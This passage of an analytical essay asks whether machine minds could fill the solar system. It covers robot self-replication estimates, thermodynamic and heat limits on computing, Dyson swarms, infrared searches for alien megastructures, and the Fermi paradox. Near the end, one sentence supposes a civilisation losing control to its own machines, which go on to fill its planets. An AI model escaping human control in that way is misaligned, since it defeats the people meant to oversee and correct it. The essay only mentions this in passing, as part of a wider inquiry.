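1. AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Better workers, better-run firms and former office workers taking manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
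2. Robots replace the human workers, and networks of automated factories make more robots and more factories.
3. Very small machines build things atom by atom. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates for the start of the second stage. The first compares the value of factories with what they produce. American manufacturers hold physical capital worth about two years of the value they add, which suggests it could double in two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to manage factories better.

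Their second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small part of its factory's cost, since the factory will make robots for years. Doubling the number of robots every few months would require new factories much sooner. Accounting for this lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Free mental labour could then halve the cost of making robots and shorten the doubling time to about a year.

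The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both calculations use American data on physical capital. They also call their work a rough research note and prefer the first method to the second.

Davidson and Hadshar differ more from Binder in what they expect next. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, starting at one a year. The first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on, so the doubling time would fall below a week within six years. By then there would be about 260,000 times as many robots.

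The rule must eventually fail, because it implies infinitely fast growth after six years. Davidson and Hadshar look to animals for a limit. They think machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible for something with a brain, but a fruit fly does not have to make microchips, and it grows in an environment that already contains its food. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might impose.

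### Chips and other long supply chains

Commenters on Binder's first part thought advanced computer chips were the most likely bottleneck. Chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build, and one commenter suggested a chip shortage might appear only after the economy had doubled several times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that starting more factories earlier can make up for long lead times.

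That works if builders can start more factories. Even with 398 sectors, the tables average many products together, so the average could hide a machine that is much harder to make than the rest. Binder admits that he might have missed a chip bottleneck for this reason. In the energy study, he also accepts that robots, vehicles and chips may limit growth more than power does, since their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from basic physics.

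A chip shortage would weaken the saturation argument more than it would slow growth. An economy could double its steelworks every year using older chips to control its robots, but it would have little hardware for running more minds. Another commenter pointed out that older kinds of chips would be easier to mass-produce. Minds could run on those too, though each would need more hardware and electricity.

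People might also have to keep doing a few jobs. Binder answers that if one task in twenty still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other nineteen tasks could move into that one. He assumes that they could all learn it, which is much more plausible for tightening bolts than for repairing a chip factory.

### What is possible and what is likely

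A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder wrote that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This seems right, since the input-output tables don't show whether AI will learn to do all the work or whether anyone will choose to grow that fast.

Binder's commenters also asked who would want so much output, a question that had come up in the debate over Hanson's uploads. One suggested factory owners in an arms race, or owners who wanted to remake the world to suit an ideology. Another thought these scenarios were too specific to be a normal extension of today's economy. Binder's calculation can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes the share of output that people reinvest.

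So far, the number of robots has grown slowly. Davidson and Hadshar reported in 2025 that its most recent doubling had taken six years. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), there were 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The total rose 9% that year, and at that rate would double in about eight years. The federation expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029, about a third more than in 2025.

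Few of the humanoid robots in these calculations have been sold so far. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that many of those sold in 2025 did no productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to collect data for training AI. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) says that humanoids often need a human operator and lack a strong business case in industry.

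This slow growth is weak evidence against premise 5. People still build most of the world's robots and buy only as many as they can use, whereas Binder's calculation is about robots that replace the people. Other popular products have grown faster even with human labour. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

Humanoids may soon do the same. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, a doubling about every 13 months. But if human workers still made and operated the robots, shipments could grow that fast for years without any self-reproduction. A drop in the number of people needed to build and run each new robot factory would be better evidence of progress toward self-reproduction.

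## Physical calculations of how many minds matter and energy can run

Factories that need no people can still run out of materials, energy or places to put their heat. Premise 6 is that these limits leave room for vastly more minds than exist now. It is the easiest of the seven premises to check, because astronomers know the masses of the planets and the Sun's energy output very well.

### How many minds the planets could store

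The best-known estimate is in the 1992 essay by Moravec that imagined the universe as one great computer network. It goes as follows:

1. The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms.
2. If every 100 atoms store one bit, they can store 10^54 bits.
3. A human mind takes up less than 10^15 bits. A simulated body and surroundings take a thousand times more, which makes about 10^18 bits per person.
4. A city of a million people therefore takes 10^24 bits.
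5. The solar system has room for 10^30 such cities.

The assumptions about storage are reasonable. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that the connections in a human brain amount to 100 terabytes of data, or about 8 × 10^14 bits. DNA stores a bit in fewer than 100 atoms, and researchers have already stored a few megabits at two thirds of DNA's full density. A diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as zeros and ones would store data much more densely. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of it could hold all the world's data plus the brain connections of everyone in Britain.

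More than 99% of those atoms are in the Sun and have to stay there if its light is to be used. The planets have only about 10^54 atoms between them, mostly hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn, and could store 10^28 of Moravec's cities. Even the four rocky planets, with about 3 × 10^50 atoms, could store 3 × 10^24.

But a stored mind doesn't think unless it is run, and running it means constantly changing bits, which takes energy. The 10^28 cities would have 10^34 inhabitants, and at the 20 watts a human brain uses, they would need about 500 million times the Sun's output. If they took turns running on the Sun's output, each would get one second of thought every 17 years.

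### The energy that thinking takes

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At 20 watts per brain, that is enough to power about 2 × 10^25 brains, or more than two quadrillion for each person alive. Today's AI servers use about 400 watts per brain-equivalent, so they could run about 10^24 minds on the same power.

Better hardware could in principle use far less energy than a brain. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The information about which state the bit was in can't physically disappear, so it becomes extra disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat.

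Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each of the 10^15 operations a second in a brain-equivalent erases a thousand bits, the mind could run on 0.003 watts, and the Sun could power about 10^29 of them. A brain uses about 7,000 times this minimum and today's servers about 140,000 times, so 2 × 10^25 minds is a ceiling only if they are no more efficient than ours.

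A reversible computer avoids Landauer's minimum energy use for erasing information by never erasing any, so each of its steps could also run backwards. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, notes that such a machine might use less energy than Landauer's limit but would still need energy to remove its errors.

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast matter can compute. A system with energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state, where *h* is Planck's constant. In 2000, Seth Lloyd applied this rule to one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, and got about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. That is equivalent to 5 × 10^35 brains, far more than the Sun could power at 20 watts each. But a kilogram that used all its energy this way would be a ball of radiation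 at hundreds of millions of degrees. No known design comes near this limit, so it has no practical effect on the number of minds.

The speed of light limits the size of each mind more than the number of minds. Signals take about 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a mind that thought at human speed could span a continent. One that thought a million times faster would have to fit into about three metres. Moravec pointed out that faster thinking also makes places seem further apart. Light from the Sun reaches the Earth in about eight minutes, but to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a message over that distance would seem to take nearly six days. A solar system filled with fast-thinking matter would probably contain a great many separate minds, because a single huge one would spend most of its time waiting for its own signals.

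### Why heat is the first limit on Earth

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. DSHR's Blog (2026) calls this problem the "Kelvin limit" and lists it as one of five limits on the growth of AI data centres. It also reports a projection that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050.

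About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. According to Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), 30% of this is reflected, so the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. The world now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If that doubled about six times, the waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre. That is similar to the net warming effect of human activity so far, and would add to it.

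Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. They add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. But the supply of sunlight is limited, so even covering the whole planet with perfect panels would allow only about seven more doublings.

The table shows how many minds different amounts of power could run, if all of it went to running them.

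| Power | Watts | Doublings from now | Minds at 400 watts | Minds at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use today | 2 × 10^13 | 0 | 5 × 10^10 | 10^12 |
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 6 | 3 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^13 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 13 | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 |
| The most that an Earth at 100 °C could radiate | 6 × 10^17 | 15 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 |
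| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |

Premise 6 looks fairly safe even on Earth. The 1% limit would allow about 360 minds per living person on today's servers. But if a mind needs a hundred times more computing than the central estimate, that falls to fewer than four per person, which is too few to count as "vastly more". In space, a factor of a hundred matters much less, since it removes fewer than seven of the 44 doublings.

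The fourth row assumes that the builders don't care about the climate. Even if they let the oceans boil and blocked out the Sun, they would gain only about nine doublings over the 1% limit. The brains they could run would weigh less than a hundred-millionth of what the Earth weighs. A commenter on *This Can't Go On* calculates that the Earth's whole mass would make about 5 × 10^14 times as many human brains as there are today. Packed into a ball the size of the Earth, those brains would need a surface at about 40,000 °C to get rid of their heat. A planet has so little surface for its volume that using most of its matter for thinking would require taking it apart and spreading out the pieces.

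If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the rate in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, it would double 44 times and match the Sun's output in about 1,300 years. Kurzweil's 22nd-century date requires a doubling at least every four years, and Binder's yearly doublings would take 44 years.

After that, growth would have to slow down. The same commenter counts about 1,000 more stars that travellers could reach in 50 years at close to the speed of light, and about 7,600 in 150 years. Even if every star were as useful as the Sun, there would be fewer than three doublings in the last 100 of those years.

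### Catching the Sun's output

If waste heat has to stay below 1% of absorbed sunlight, 38 of the 44 doublings must happen away from Earth. A few companies already plan to put data centres in orbit. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the main argument for this is that energy would be cheaper, because sunlight in the right orbits is stronger and more constant than on the ground.

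Cooling is harder in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to be radiated. Hot surfaces radiate much more heat than cool ones, because the amount rises with the fourth power of their temperature in kelvins. Elon Musk has talked about running chips 20% hotter on that scale, which would halve the mass of the radiators. But the World Economic Forum (2026) points out that this means another 50 to 70 °C, which today's chips couldn't survive. Current leakage and error rates rise exponentially as chips get hotter.

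Spreading the hardware out makes its heat manageable. A thin black plate that faces the Sun from the Earth's distance and radiates from both sides settles at about 60 °C, which ordinary electronics can tolerate. A civilisation could in principle keep adding such plates, with chips on the back, until they blocked most of the Sun's light.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that advanced civilisations might surround their stars in roughly this way. He soon explained that a solid shell was mechanically impossible and that he meant many separate objects in orbit, now called a Dyson swarm. Nobody has come close to building one. Wright puts the total area of solar panels in Earth orbit at roughly 0.1 square kilometres, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

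Wright's analysis treats a swarm as a machine that takes in starlight and gives out heat. The swarm has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs, because storing the Sun's output would soon blow it apart. A complete swarm can only cool from its outer side, since heat radiated inwards lands on the Sun or on other parts of the swarm. By Wright's formula, a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would run at about 120 °C. Cooling it to 60 °C would take twice the area.

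A swarm working at Landauer's limit gets more computing out of the same light if it is bigger and colder, because erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature. But doubling the swarm's mass increases its computing by only about 20%. Builders with too little material to catch most of the light do best to place their machines as close to the star as the machines can withstand. Wright therefore expects swarms to be small and hot, although ordinary chips would need to stay much further out than his ideal machines.

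Another well-known design is the "Matrioshka brain", which Robert Bradbury named after Russian nesting dolls. An inner shell of computers runs on sunlight, a larger and cooler shell runs on the first one's waste heat, and so on outwards. Wright shows that nesting doesn't increase the total amount of computing for computers at Landauer's limit, because the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell fix that total. Inner shells only change where the computing happens, and they reduce the total if the shells convert energy less than perfectly.

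Nesting could help computers that work far above Landauer's limit, as all of today's do. If an operation uses the same energy at any temperature, a joule can do useful work in one shell and then again, as cooler heat, in the next. Five perfect shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvins would get three to four times as much use out of the sunlight as one shell. But the coldest would have to be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, with over two million times the area of a shell at the Earth's distance. A few nested shells would add only about two doublings to the 44.

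Swarms would also need constant maintenance. Project Dyson (2026) reports a study by the astronomer Brian Lacki finding that collisions would destroy most unattended swarms within a few million years. Minds living in a swarm could presumably steer its pieces to avoid collisions.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using Mercury as the raw material, because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half its mass would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick around the Sun at Mercury's distance. They would shape this into mirrors that focus sunlight on power plants. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury itself and then feeds on its own output:

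- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable energy, which is about 3 gigawatts for the first square kilometre.
- A tenth of that energy throws material off the planet. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, this comes to about 33 kilograms a second.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and putting it in orbit takes five years.

On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in five years to build about 670 square kilometres more. Six such rounds of growth would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

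Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. But energy and the five-year delay are the only limits on growth in the plan. The mines, refineries and launchers would also have to multiply 670-fold every five years, doubling about every six months. Binder's estimates suggest that a robot economy might grow this fast on Earth once it had adapted its methods, but Mercury has no industry to start from.

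Heat is a more definite problem. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman observes that a large fraction of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury towards the end of the plan. If all of the Sun's output went there and turned to heat, the surface would reach 97,000 kelvins. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvins, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

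Suppose each joule spent lifting material off Mercury also produces a joule of heat. Radiating that heat away from a surface at 2,000 kelvins would take about 850 years, which limits how fast the planet could be taken apart. At 1,000 kelvins, which machinery might survive, it would take about 14,000 years.

Thinner collectors would avoid most of the delay. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the collectors weighed a hundredth as much, builders would need to remove only a hundredth of Mercury, and the time needed would fall from 850 years to about 14. Builders could also mine asteroids, which have far more surface for each tonne to be lifted, but the whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. So heat seems to rule out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but not catching most of the Sun's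 light.

The computers would weigh more than the collectors. A 12-kilowatt AI server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so servers using the Sun's whole output would weigh about 4 × 10^24 kilograms, or 70% of the Earth's mass. The rocky planets together weigh about three times as much as those servers, and the outer planets contain a good deal more rock and ice. Energy would therefore run out before matter, but much less matter would be left over than Moravec's count of atoms suggests.

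Matter could become a tighter limit than energy if computers became far more efficient without becoming lighter. Landauer's limit allows 10^29 minds, but using all the matter in the planets, including Jupiter's hydrogen, would provide only about 20 grams for each.

### Factories on other worlds

All these designs need an industry in space that can make more of itself. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory that would start on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, with a power station, ore refineries, workshops and its own spacecraft. Shubov estimates that after about 50 doublings it would weigh 10^19 tons and produce 3 × 10^24 watts, just under 1% of the Sun's output. The stages he describes add up to between 55 and 63 doublings, which would add only about a decade at one doubling a year.

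Shubov doesn't commit to a doubling time, but his figures for individual machines are encouraging. A 25-ton machine for making steel pipe can produce its own weight in pipe in two days, and he expects a machine making typical parts to take 12 to 20 days to produce its own weight. These figures leave out mining, refining and building the power supply, so they are a poor guide to how fast a whole factory could double.

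His factory also falls short of what premise 5 requires. Away from the Moon, it needs astronauts, and their numbers have to grow almost as fast as the factory. It also imports its most complicated parts from Earth until quite late. He thinks a factory that needed no people might be far beyond present technology. Machine minds that could do the astronauts' work would remove the need for astronauts, but he doesn't assume them.

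Shubov intends the finished civilisation to support 10^16 people in great comfort, with about 300 megawatts each. The same power could run 15 million times as many minds at 20 watts each, if the inhabitants preferred that.

Having to import parts could be a serious problem for a civilisation of computers. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a design for a small spacecraft that could copy about 70% of its own mass with technology that exists or soon will. The other 30% includes the microchips, which the spacecraft has to bring with it. If a colony has to import 30% of everything it builds, each tonne from Earth supports only about 3.3 tonnes of growth, and the colony can't multiply faster than the shipments do.

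Launching can also limit growth. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) describes a much smaller project, in which about 5.5 billion mirrors orbiting Mars would reflect sunlight to stations on the planet's surface. The stations would beam enough power to Earth to meet its 2019 energy use. Each mirror and its equipment would weigh about 290 kilograms, and a long electromagnetic track would launch one into orbit every five seconds.

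With a single track, the swarm soon has plenty of energy to build more mirrors, but the track can't launch them any faster. The swarm then grows by the same number of mirrors each year, and after 125 years it still has less than a sixth of what it needs. When Smith adds a track every year, the project takes 47 years if 90% of the power goes back into construction, or 83 years if half does.

Adding one track a year makes the total grow with the square of the time, not exponentially as Smith says. At that pace, it would take about 30 million years to launch enough mirrors to catch all the Sun's light. If the number of tracks doubled every year instead, and the factories and power supply kept up, it would take about 50 years.

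## Astronomical searches for matter already put to use

Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if civilisations arose near them and behaved as the saturation argument predicts, some should have surrounded their stars with machines long ago. Since the sky shows no apparent sign of such machines, one could conclude that at least one of the seven premises is false.

Telescopes can test only the larger versions of the claim, though. A planet that used all the sunlight it absorbed to run minds would use less than a billionth of its star's output, too little for any survey to detect. A single superintelligent computer would be even harder to spot. The searches so far have been for civilisations that use a large part of the light from a star or a galaxy.

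### What a filled system would look like

A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, running at about 120 °C, would shine most strongly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, roughly 15 times the wavelength at which the Sun is brightest. A distant astronomer could detect it in the infrared but would not see the star in visible light. If the swarm caught only a tenth of the light, the star would look slightly dimmer in visible light and much brighter in the infrared than a bare star of its type.

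Unfortunately, dust also absorbs starlight and emits infrared. It surrounds young stars, fills galaxies that are forming many new stars, and hides the black holes at the centres of some other galaxies. But dust also reddens the light that gets past it, while waste heat needn't come with reddening, so a galaxy with a lot of infrared and little reddening would be suspicious.

### Searches of whole galaxies

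In 1975 Michael Hart argued that a spacefaring species would settle its whole galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. If so, most galaxies should be either empty of such species or full of them. Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for full galaxies among about 100,000 that NASA's WISE satellite had imaged in infrared (*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, 2015). None could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty gave off enough infrared to be turning over half of it into heat, but these are probably ordinary galaxies with a lot of dust and star formation.

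Two searches in 2026 set tighter limits. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, searched 19,617 galaxies and concluded that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could be turning 21% of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at room temperature. If a fraction 3/*n* of galaxies were doing this, a search of *n* galaxies would include none of them only 5% of the time, so finding none makes a higher fraction unlikely.

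Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on a galaxy's waste heat, never detect it. It also leaves out galaxies with very strong infrared, which might include a fully occupied one. They studied just 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each, and found that adding a light-collecting swarm to the model never improved the match. When they added artificial swarms to the data, their method could detect those taking as little as 4–5% of the light in galaxies with little star formation. They infer that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms taking a quarter of their starlight.

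These results are strong evidence against warm, galaxy-wide saturation, but cold saturation is harder to exclude. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that builders who are short of material should produce fairly warm heat, while those who want the most computing from a limited energy supply should run much colder and emit their heat at submillimetre wavelengths, which infrared surveys would miss. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search by Brian Lacki that covered about three million galaxies and found none that was both wholly enclosed and only just warmer than empty space. That search does not rule out partial swarms at low temperatures.

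### Project Hephaistos and its seven stars

Galaxy surveys would miss a civilisation that filled its own planetary system and never left, so astronomers have to check stars one at a time to find one. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven that emit extra infrared light with no known explanation. All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, cool and very common. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing else odd about the stars, and no sign that they were young enough to have the dust usually found around young stars.

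But at 12 micrometres, the WISE satellite can't separate objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star. Radio observations soon supported this explanation, because three of the seven candidates had a radio source nearby and M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then compared the exact positions of the starlight and the infrared. The James Webb Space Telescope took much sharper images of candidates D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away that accounts for the extra infrared.

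| Candidate | Temperature of the supposed swarm | Starlight it would catch | Evidence by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Radio source nearby, probably a background galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Radio source, very likely a background galaxy |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Another object 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy in Webb images |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy in Webb images |
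| F | 176 K | 17% | Weak signs of a background object |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |

The Hephaistos team had expected few such coincidences because it multiplied the chance of one by the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at both of its longer wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. Multiplying by all 5 million stars instead gives about six galaxies within an arcsecond of a star, although Zackrisson and colleagues consider this estimate too crude because other checks would have caught some of those galaxies. They think it entirely possible that faint, dusty galaxies explain all seven candidates.

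Candidate D had shown no obvious sign of a background galaxy in Ren and colleagues' checks, so passing those checks isn't very reassuring. Candidate I, one of three stars that Korn and colleagues added to the original seven, has passed them too. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes a new candidate whose infrared excess could still come from warm dust or a hidden background source. Given the Hephaistos results, a swarm is an unlikely explanation.

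Even if every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the search provides little evidence about rare swarms. It sampled five million stars, about one in 60,000 of those in the Milky Way. If a thousand stars scattered through the Milky Way had swarms, the chance that the sample included even one of them would be under 2%.

### How much an empty sky should count

Suppose someone is undecided between two views. On the first, one civilisation in ten fills its surroundings in a way that astronomers would notice. On the second, none ever does. Each view starts with a probability of 50%. If the places already searched should contain *m* other civilisations on average, all old enough to have finished, the chance of seeing nothing is e^(−*m*/10) on the first view and 1 on the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first view after seeing nothing is

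e^(−*m*/10) / (1 + e^(−*m*/10)).

| Civilisations expected in the places searched | Chance of seeing nothing if one in ten saturates | Confidence in saturation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | Just under 50% |

An empty sky is strong evidence that civilisations rarely saturate matter with intelligence if civilisations are common, but almost irrelevant if they are rare. Suppose someone thinks civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare, and equally likely to saturate often or rarely. Seeing nothing practically eliminates one of the four combinations, in which civilisations are common and often saturate. Confidence that they often saturate then falls from 50% to 33%, while confidence that they are rare rises from 50% to 67%. For someone who was already 90% sure that civilisations are rare, confidence that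 they often saturate would fall only from 50% to 47%.

If there is a 20% chance that saturated regions are too cold for the surveys to identify, confidence in the top row falls only to 17% instead of almost zero.

### Perhaps nobody else is there

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the extraterrestrials were. People usually approach his question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

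The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and at that rate an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

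The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use their own estimates to calculate an average of 27 million civilisations per galaxy, yet a 52% chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then take account of the 2015 galaxy survey, assuming even odds that filling a galaxy is possible and a 1% chance that a civilisation manages it if so. This raises the chance that we are alone to 66% for our galaxy and 54% for the observable universe.

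"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that we may well be alone in the observable universe, mostly because of one very wide guess. It uses a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins, which a biologist who thinks that life starts easily will not accept. Finding life on another planet that clearly began independently would weaken the paper's explanation for the empty sky, and would make the empty sky a bigger problem for the idea that intelligence will saturate matter.

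### Perhaps they are far away, or waiting

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) suggests that expanding civilisations exist but are hard to see before they arrive. If one started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light, its first light would reach us after a billion years and its ships after two billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. It would therefore be visible for only the second half of its journey. If it spread at 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only the last tenth. If it had already arrived, it would probably have prevented humans from evolving, so we could only find ourselves in a place it hadn't reached.

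Hanson and colleagues believe such civilisations exist because humans seem to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, the chance of completing *n* of them rises as the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future, unless expanding civilisations fill the universe first and leave no room for latecomers. Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and could meet us in 200 million to 2 billion years.

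Planets of small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life, which would make humans much less early. The model also assumes that some civilisations expand and visibly change what they control. It therefore explains how saturation could be common on the largest scale without our seeing it, but it is hardly independent evidence that saturation happens.

A third possibility is that civilisations have claimed their matter and are waiting to use it. Erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, and the radiation that fills space, now at about 3 kelvins, will cool to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvins in 1.4 trillion years. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a civilisation could get up to 10^30 times as much computing from its energy by waiting until then. Such a civilisation would have to coordinate its members, defend its territory and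 stay nearly invisible.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the calculation assumes a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. The computer could instead use anything out of balance, such as a hot object next to a cold one. The temperature difference can drive an engine that clears the computer's memory, and waiting for space to cool doesn't increase how many bits it can erase. Waiting helps only once a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up.

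The rebuttal seems right, and the waiting theory has another problem. The theory predicts that sleeping civilisations would suppress processes that waste resources they want later. But stars still shine into empty space, which looks like that kind of waste.

### Perhaps a premise usually fails

The rival reading is that civilisations are fairly common but rarely saturate the matter around them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) attributes the silence to "mundanity", meaning that other civilisations never get much beyond ordinary technology. In that case premise 5 or 6 might fail for reasons not covered by the calculations made on Earth. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes instead that machines do spread between the stars, but quietly and without using much energy. This would be consistent with interstellar expansion but not with premise 4, since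 the machines would leave nearly all the matter and energy unused.

Extinction may not explain why astronomers have not found matter filled with intelligence. A civilisation that destroyed itself in a nuclear war would leave its planets unfilled, but if a civilisation lost control to its own machines, the machines could still fill them.

If civilisations are common, whatever stops them from expanding must be extremely reliable. In Hanson and colleagues' model, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become expansive. A physical or economic barrier could be that reliable, because it would be the same everywhere. If the obstacle were instead a decision not to expand, almost every civilisation would have to make that decision separately and keep to it for millions of years.

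## Whether anyone would choose saturation or prevent it

Few people have said they want the solar system filled with computers, which could be a good reason to expect that nobody will fill it. The usual reply is that most people's wishes hardly matter, because whoever expands fastest will end up owning nearly everything.

Suppose a thousand owners start with equal amounts of machinery. One of them doubles her holdings every year, and the other 999 are content with what they have. After ten years she owns half of all the machinery, and after 17 years more than 99%. The others have lost no machinery, so they may see no reason to object. If the others also doubled their holdings, but every two years, she would need about 20 years to reach half.

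Countries would face similar pressure. In Binder's example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a country that reinvests everything would, after ten years, have about 55 times the output of a rival that saves half, if neither changed how much it saved. The rival would probably start saving more long before then, but that would only make both grow faster.

But this kind of competition rewards growth rather than running minds. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations builds very few data centres. An owner who cared only about growth might cover Mercury with steelworks and machine tools, so the argument needs another reason why the owner would turn them into computers.

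### Moravec's market of minds

Moravec's *The Senses Have No Future* (1997) suggests a reason. Robots at the frontier race to claim unused matter. Behind the frontier, every robot has neighbours and can expand only at their expense, by force, threats, persuasion or merger. Moravec expects the more powerful mind to win nearly all of these contests. To keep up, each robot has to turn its limbs and inert matter into computing parts.

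In his 1992 essay, Moravec describes minds in such a place selling their work for memory space and computing time. Some convert raw matter into computers, while others sell inventions, arrange deals, run banks or make art. Those that don't earn enough to keep running shrink, disappear or merge with others, much as companies do. This market could fill the solar system with minds even if none of them wanted that outcome.

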